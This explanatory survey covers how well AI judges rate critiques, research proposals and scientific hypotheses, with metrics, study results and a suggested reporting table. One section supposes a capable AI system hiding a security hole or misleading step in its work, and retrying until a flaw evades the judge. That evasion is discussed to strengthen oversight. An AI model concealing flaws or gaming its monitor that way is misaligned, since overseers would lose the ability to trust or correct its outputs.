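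Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so LMCA largely measures agreement with one expert. To see how far others agree with her, Cooper and colleagues compared her first ratings with those of three other raters and of GPT-5, then the best model. The error is a weighted average of the differences across the criteria:

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
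| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In a separate test, four to six people each rated up to 52 of the same critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. They had often arisen because one rater read the position or the critique differently, or wanted more detail before accepting that a critique refuted its target.

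Small disagreements between ratings matter more for close pairs. Cooper and colleagues found that when two ratings between 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, the difference sometimes had no concrete reason. Near the ends of the scale, even the difference between ratings of 0.01 and 0.1 usually had a clear cause. A pair of middling critiques rated 0.45 and 0.55 may therefore have no dependable label, even though a pair rated 0.01 and 0.1, which is about as far apart, may have one.

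### An error measure that discounts close pairs

LMCA's ranking error charges a judge for each pair it gets wrong, in proportion to the experts' rating difference. Take two critiques of the same position, with expert ratings $r_i > r_j$ and judge's ratings $\hat r_i$ and $\hat r_j$. The loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j)\times\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j,\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j,\\ 1 & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j.\end{cases}$$

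The ranking error is the average loss over all pairs of critiques of a position, averaged again over positions. Here are invented ratings of four critiques by an expert and two judges:

| Critique | Expert | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The four critiques make six pairs, and each judge gets five of them right, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 83%. Judge 1 swaps only B and C, which the expert rated 0.05 apart, so its ranking error is 0.05/6, or 0.008. Judge 2 swaps A and B, which are 0.55 apart, so its error is 0.092, eleven times as high. Guessing would give an error of 0.229.

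Cooper and colleagues use the weighting because mistakes about narrow preferences seem less important, and because noise in the ratings makes it less certain that they are mistakes. Both reasons are sound for a general ranking of judges, but the weighted measure can't show whether a judge is any good on close pairs. If a fifth of all pairs are 0.05 apart, a judge that gets every one of them wrong adds only 0.01 to its error. Judge 1 in the example has an excellent score even though it got the only close pair it was given wrong.

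In 2025, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 on 856 pairs, compared with 0.173 for guessing. Guessing loses half the rating difference on average, so the average difference must have been about 0.35, and the pairs GPT-5 misjudged accounted for about 23% of the total rating difference. Letting models reason at length before rating had little effect and sometimes made them worse.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The main score is now the correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes the results. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

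In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, which has an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of consistency and decision theory make up the other 40%. Even with perfect marks on those tests, Opus 5 would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling and loosely expect judges to start reaching it around August 2027.

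A judge can also have a high overall correlation with quality and still perform poorly on close pairs. Suppose the quality of critiques has a standard deviation of 0.30 and a judge's ratings correlate with quality at 0.75. If the judge makes random errors of the same typical size everywhere, its correlation falls to 0.35 among critiques whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.10. The correlation falls because the errors stay the same size while the differences the judge has to detect get smaller.

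### Learning to reject weak arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) shows what a judge can learn from these ratings. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. They calculated the score by averaging the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The model is therefore a pointwise generative judge, and one pass gives a fine-grained score that doesn't vary between runs.

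Before any training, they compared these quick ratings with the average of three ratings that each followed written reasoning. Opus 4.8 doesn't reveal its probabilities, so for its quick rating they turned off extended thinking and averaged eight answers on a scale from 0 to 99. These are the ranking errors:

| Model | Quick rating | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
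| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Written reasoning helped Qwen slightly and cut Opus's error by almost a quarter. The test was small, but it suggests that written reasoning now helps the strongest judges more than it did in 2025.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen on the experts' ratings. Their loss gives partial credit for digits near the right one. If $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the digit scale and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to digit $k$, a loss of this kind has the form

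$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k, \qquad q_k \propto e^{-(k-\mu)^2/2s^2},$$

where $s$ sets how widely the credit spreads. With $\mu = 5$ and $s = 1$, the target gives a probability of 40% to the digit 5, 24% each to 4 and 6, and 5% each to 3 and 7. A loss on the average digit alone would let the model match a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9. The spread also reflects the uncertainty in the expert's own rating, since a judge that answers 6 where the expert would put 5 may not be wrong.

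Fine-tuning lowered the error on all five train-test splits and closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after the usual training, and to 0.053 when the researchers trained for four times as long. The longer run used only 262 rated critiques.

Most of the improvement came from very weak critiques. The researchers looked at critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

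| Source of the weak critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average score | Untrained judge scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have taken fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. The dataset made this failure more likely, because its builders used model judges to select some of the model-written critiques, including ones the judges wrongly rated highly. The trained judge kept its lead when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it hadn't simply memorized their phrasing, but it could still be using another superficial clue that survives rewording.

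The experiment doesn't show whether the judge also got better at separating good critiques from slightly better ones. Such progress would barely change the ranking error. Ranking a critique rated 0.05 above one rated 0.85 adds as much to the error as 16 mistakes on pairs 0.05 apart, so any training that stops a judge from favoring very poor critiques will look like a large improvement. Breaking down the results by rating difference would settle the question.

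### Choosing between safety proposals

LMCA judges have an argument to check, but a judge of research proposals must also guess what would happen if someone did the work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with *TASTE*, The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (unrelated to the graphic design dataset of the same name). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

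The test consists of 92 pairs of these proposals. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, choosing the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within the range expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77%.

With 92 pairs, even 60% accuracy is weak evidence of skill. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best would have reached about 60% in roughly half of such tests. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence that its result is more than luck.

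Close quality is not the main explanation for these low scores, because Baig and colleagues left close pairs out. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least 2 points apart on the five-point scale. The wider gap made a clear difference to how often other researchers agreed with that researcher's preference:

| Minimum score difference | Proposals for the same question | Proposals for different questions |
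|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 68% | 64% |
| 2 points | 83% | 79% |

The true gaps are probably smaller than the scores suggest. Choosing the pairs that one person scored furthest apart also selects for some of that person's chance errors, and other researchers agreed with the labels only 77% of the time. But noise in the labels can't explain much of the models' failure. If the labels and the other researchers were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87%, not 77%. A judge that scored 60% against such labels would choose the better proposal only about 64% of the time.

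A better explanation is that the models give weight to the wrong things. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models often used these examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked.

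One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model could lose points because its taste differed from that person's. The researchers also had only about 10 minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion, since the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web.

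The pairs that Baig and colleagues left out are more relevant when quality is close. Before any discussion or filtering by confidence, researchers who scored proposals for the same question agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that were both revised after discussion and strongly held. In the recorded discussions, the most common causes of disagreement were different expectations about what an experiment would find (23%) and different views about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). Another 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal. More careful reading would fix the misreadings, but the other disagreements would remain. Most ordinary pairs of proposals therefore have no label good enough to show whether a judge is right.

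### Judges of scientific work

Larger studies outside AI safety find the same weakness in general-purpose judges and show that training can reduce it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated about the puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

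The researchers gave the same rubric to three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that could search the web. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any criterion. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely helped. The judges also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the model-written ones 7.30 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' 6.20. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but a judge that rarely gives a low score is of little use even for filtering out weak ideas.

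Bao and colleagues then trained a scalar model with 14 billion parameters on pairs of hypotheses rated by the same scientist. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin that grows with the rating difference. The table shows pairwise accuracy, with the two trained models tested on their own fields:

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with web search | 43% | 41% | 55% |
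| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The web-searching judge probably fell below 50% because it often gave two hypotheses nearly the same score. When model judges compared two hypotheses directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question without changing its logic could change their preferences.

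The 69% result is more impressive than it looks because Bao and colleagues left out the test pairs with the widest rating differences. If a scientist preferred the first hypothesis to the second and the second to the third, the researchers kept those two pairs and dropped the pair of first and third. However, the study doesn't show what the margin contributed.

Bao and colleagues compare their scalar model with peer reviewers, who agreed on the better of two conference submissions 61% of the time. This doesn't show that the model judges science better than reviewers do, because the tasks differed. The reviewers read whole papers in fields including computer science, physics, medicine and social science, and the 61% measures agreement between different people. The model only had to predict how one person would rank hypotheses about that person's own work.

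Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got higher accuracy from citation counts. They assembled almost 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. Their generative judge, Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. They trained it using GRPO with a reward for the right answer. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so coin tosses would score 25% and a judge that always picked the first paper would score zero. These are the results for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters:

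| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the training period | 62.2% | 83.7% |
| Papers published later | 62.3% | 74.1% |
| Conference submissions, labeled by review scores | 58.4% | 84.8% |
| Biology preprints | 53.1% | 68.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the untrained models, scored 75.7% on the first set. The result on review scores suggests that the judge learned something broader than citation counting. But the training pairs have wide gaps by design, so the experiment provides little evidence of how accurately the judge can compare papers of similar influence.

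Citations are also a poor label for oversight. In one example, Scientific Judge preferred a paper about an optimization algorithm partly because such algorithms stay in use longer than methods for creating training data. That is a sensible way to forecast popularity, but the forecast would be the same if the paper's main experiment contained a serious error. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that abstracts leave out much of what matters. In *TastyBench*, an early test, leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, and the researchers suspected that citation speed was itself a flawed measure.

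### Clear failures and hidden flaws

Some argue that a judge need only catch clear failures. Picking the worse of two nearly equal outputs does little harm, as the studies of rankings suggest, and people can examine whatever the judge lets through. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) want this kind of filter for automated research, so that AI agents don't spend time and computation on unsound methods. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, uses 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can act as that filter.

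The trained LMCA judge supports this position, since it gave none of the 100 very weak critiques a high score. But the untrained version gave high scores to 29% of those written by models, and the judges in the hypothesis study rarely rejected anything. A judge may miss a failure that is clear to an expert, so a developer can't assume a capable model will work as a filter without testing it on weak examples from the same field.

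A good filter also leaves closer, harder comparisons for whoever chooses among the proposals that pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and a filter passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. That leaves 95 sound proposals and 90 unsound ones, and those 90 are the unsound proposals the judge rated highest.

The opposing position is that oversight of strong AI systems depends on subtle differences. A capable system might hide a security hole in a program that otherwise works as well as a secure one, or include one misleading step in a safety study. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors go undetected.

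Two programs can get similar ratings even when one is much worse, if the raters miss a hidden flaw. Suppose they rate a program with a security hole 0.80 and an honest one 0.78, when the flawed program deserves 0.10. A judge that notices the hole and prefers the honest program would be marked wrong. A measure like LMCA's would penalize the judge by only 0.02, but would also give it no credit for avoiding a disaster. Discounting close pairs is reasonable when the outputs are similar in quality, but dangerous when the raters have missed a serious flaw.

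Judges can learn to find some small errors, as the best Skywork model does on RM-Bench's hard pairs. But those pairs weren't designed to get past that particular judge. A system that can see the judge's verdict and try again has an advantage. If a judge has a 10% chance of missing each new version of a flaw, and the misses are independent, at least one of 20 versions will get through 88% of the time.

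The evidence therefore supports using judges as filters where tests on known failures show that they work, but not treating a judge's preference as a sign that the preferred output is safe. In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks a winner even if both outputs have the same flaw, so checking for flaws requires a separate test that allows both to be rejected.

Developers can rely less on a judge's opinion when an experiment can settle the question. Chen and colleagues had AI agents work on ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design a series of experiments when they can see the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human experts to reach the same score. Models of the same generation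 may still be poor at judging from a proposal alone whether the work is worth doing.

### What to report about a judge

Anyone who relies on a judge for oversight should publish more than its overall accuracy. This invented report covers 600 pairs, with ratings from 0 to 1 and every pair judged in both orders:

| Rating difference | Pairs | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Winner changed with the order | Tie in at least one order | Second rater agreed with the label |
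|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 200 | 31% | 24% | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 200 | 48% | 22% | 16% | 14% | 80% |
| Over 0.4 | 200 | 88% | 4% | 5% | 3% | 95% |

The judge's overall accuracy is about 70%, with half credit for ties and changed verdicts. It can be trusted on the widest gaps, where it scores 92% and nearly matches a second rater. On the middle pairs, it scores 63% against a person's 80%, so people should check those verdicts first. It scores about 54% on the closest pairs, but a second rater agrees with only 55% of those labels, so this test can't distinguish a bad judge from a question with no clear answer.

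Results for the two presentation orders need separate columns because a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped needs a different remedy from one that is consistently wrong. Ties also need their own column and a stated scoring rule, since a tie may be correct when the responses are close in quality but a mistake when they are far apart. For the human comparison, the second rater should work independently and see the same material as the judge. It also helps if different people supply the label and the ratings used to measure the quality gap, because otherwise the same chance error can widen the gap and pick the wrong winner.

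Each row needs enough pairs to be informative. With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points, and with 50 pairs it is about 14. A report for oversight should also give the share of known bad outputs that the judge scored highly and the share of planted flaws that it missed. Pairs with planted flaws need labels from whoever planted them, since ordinary raters may overlook the flaws.
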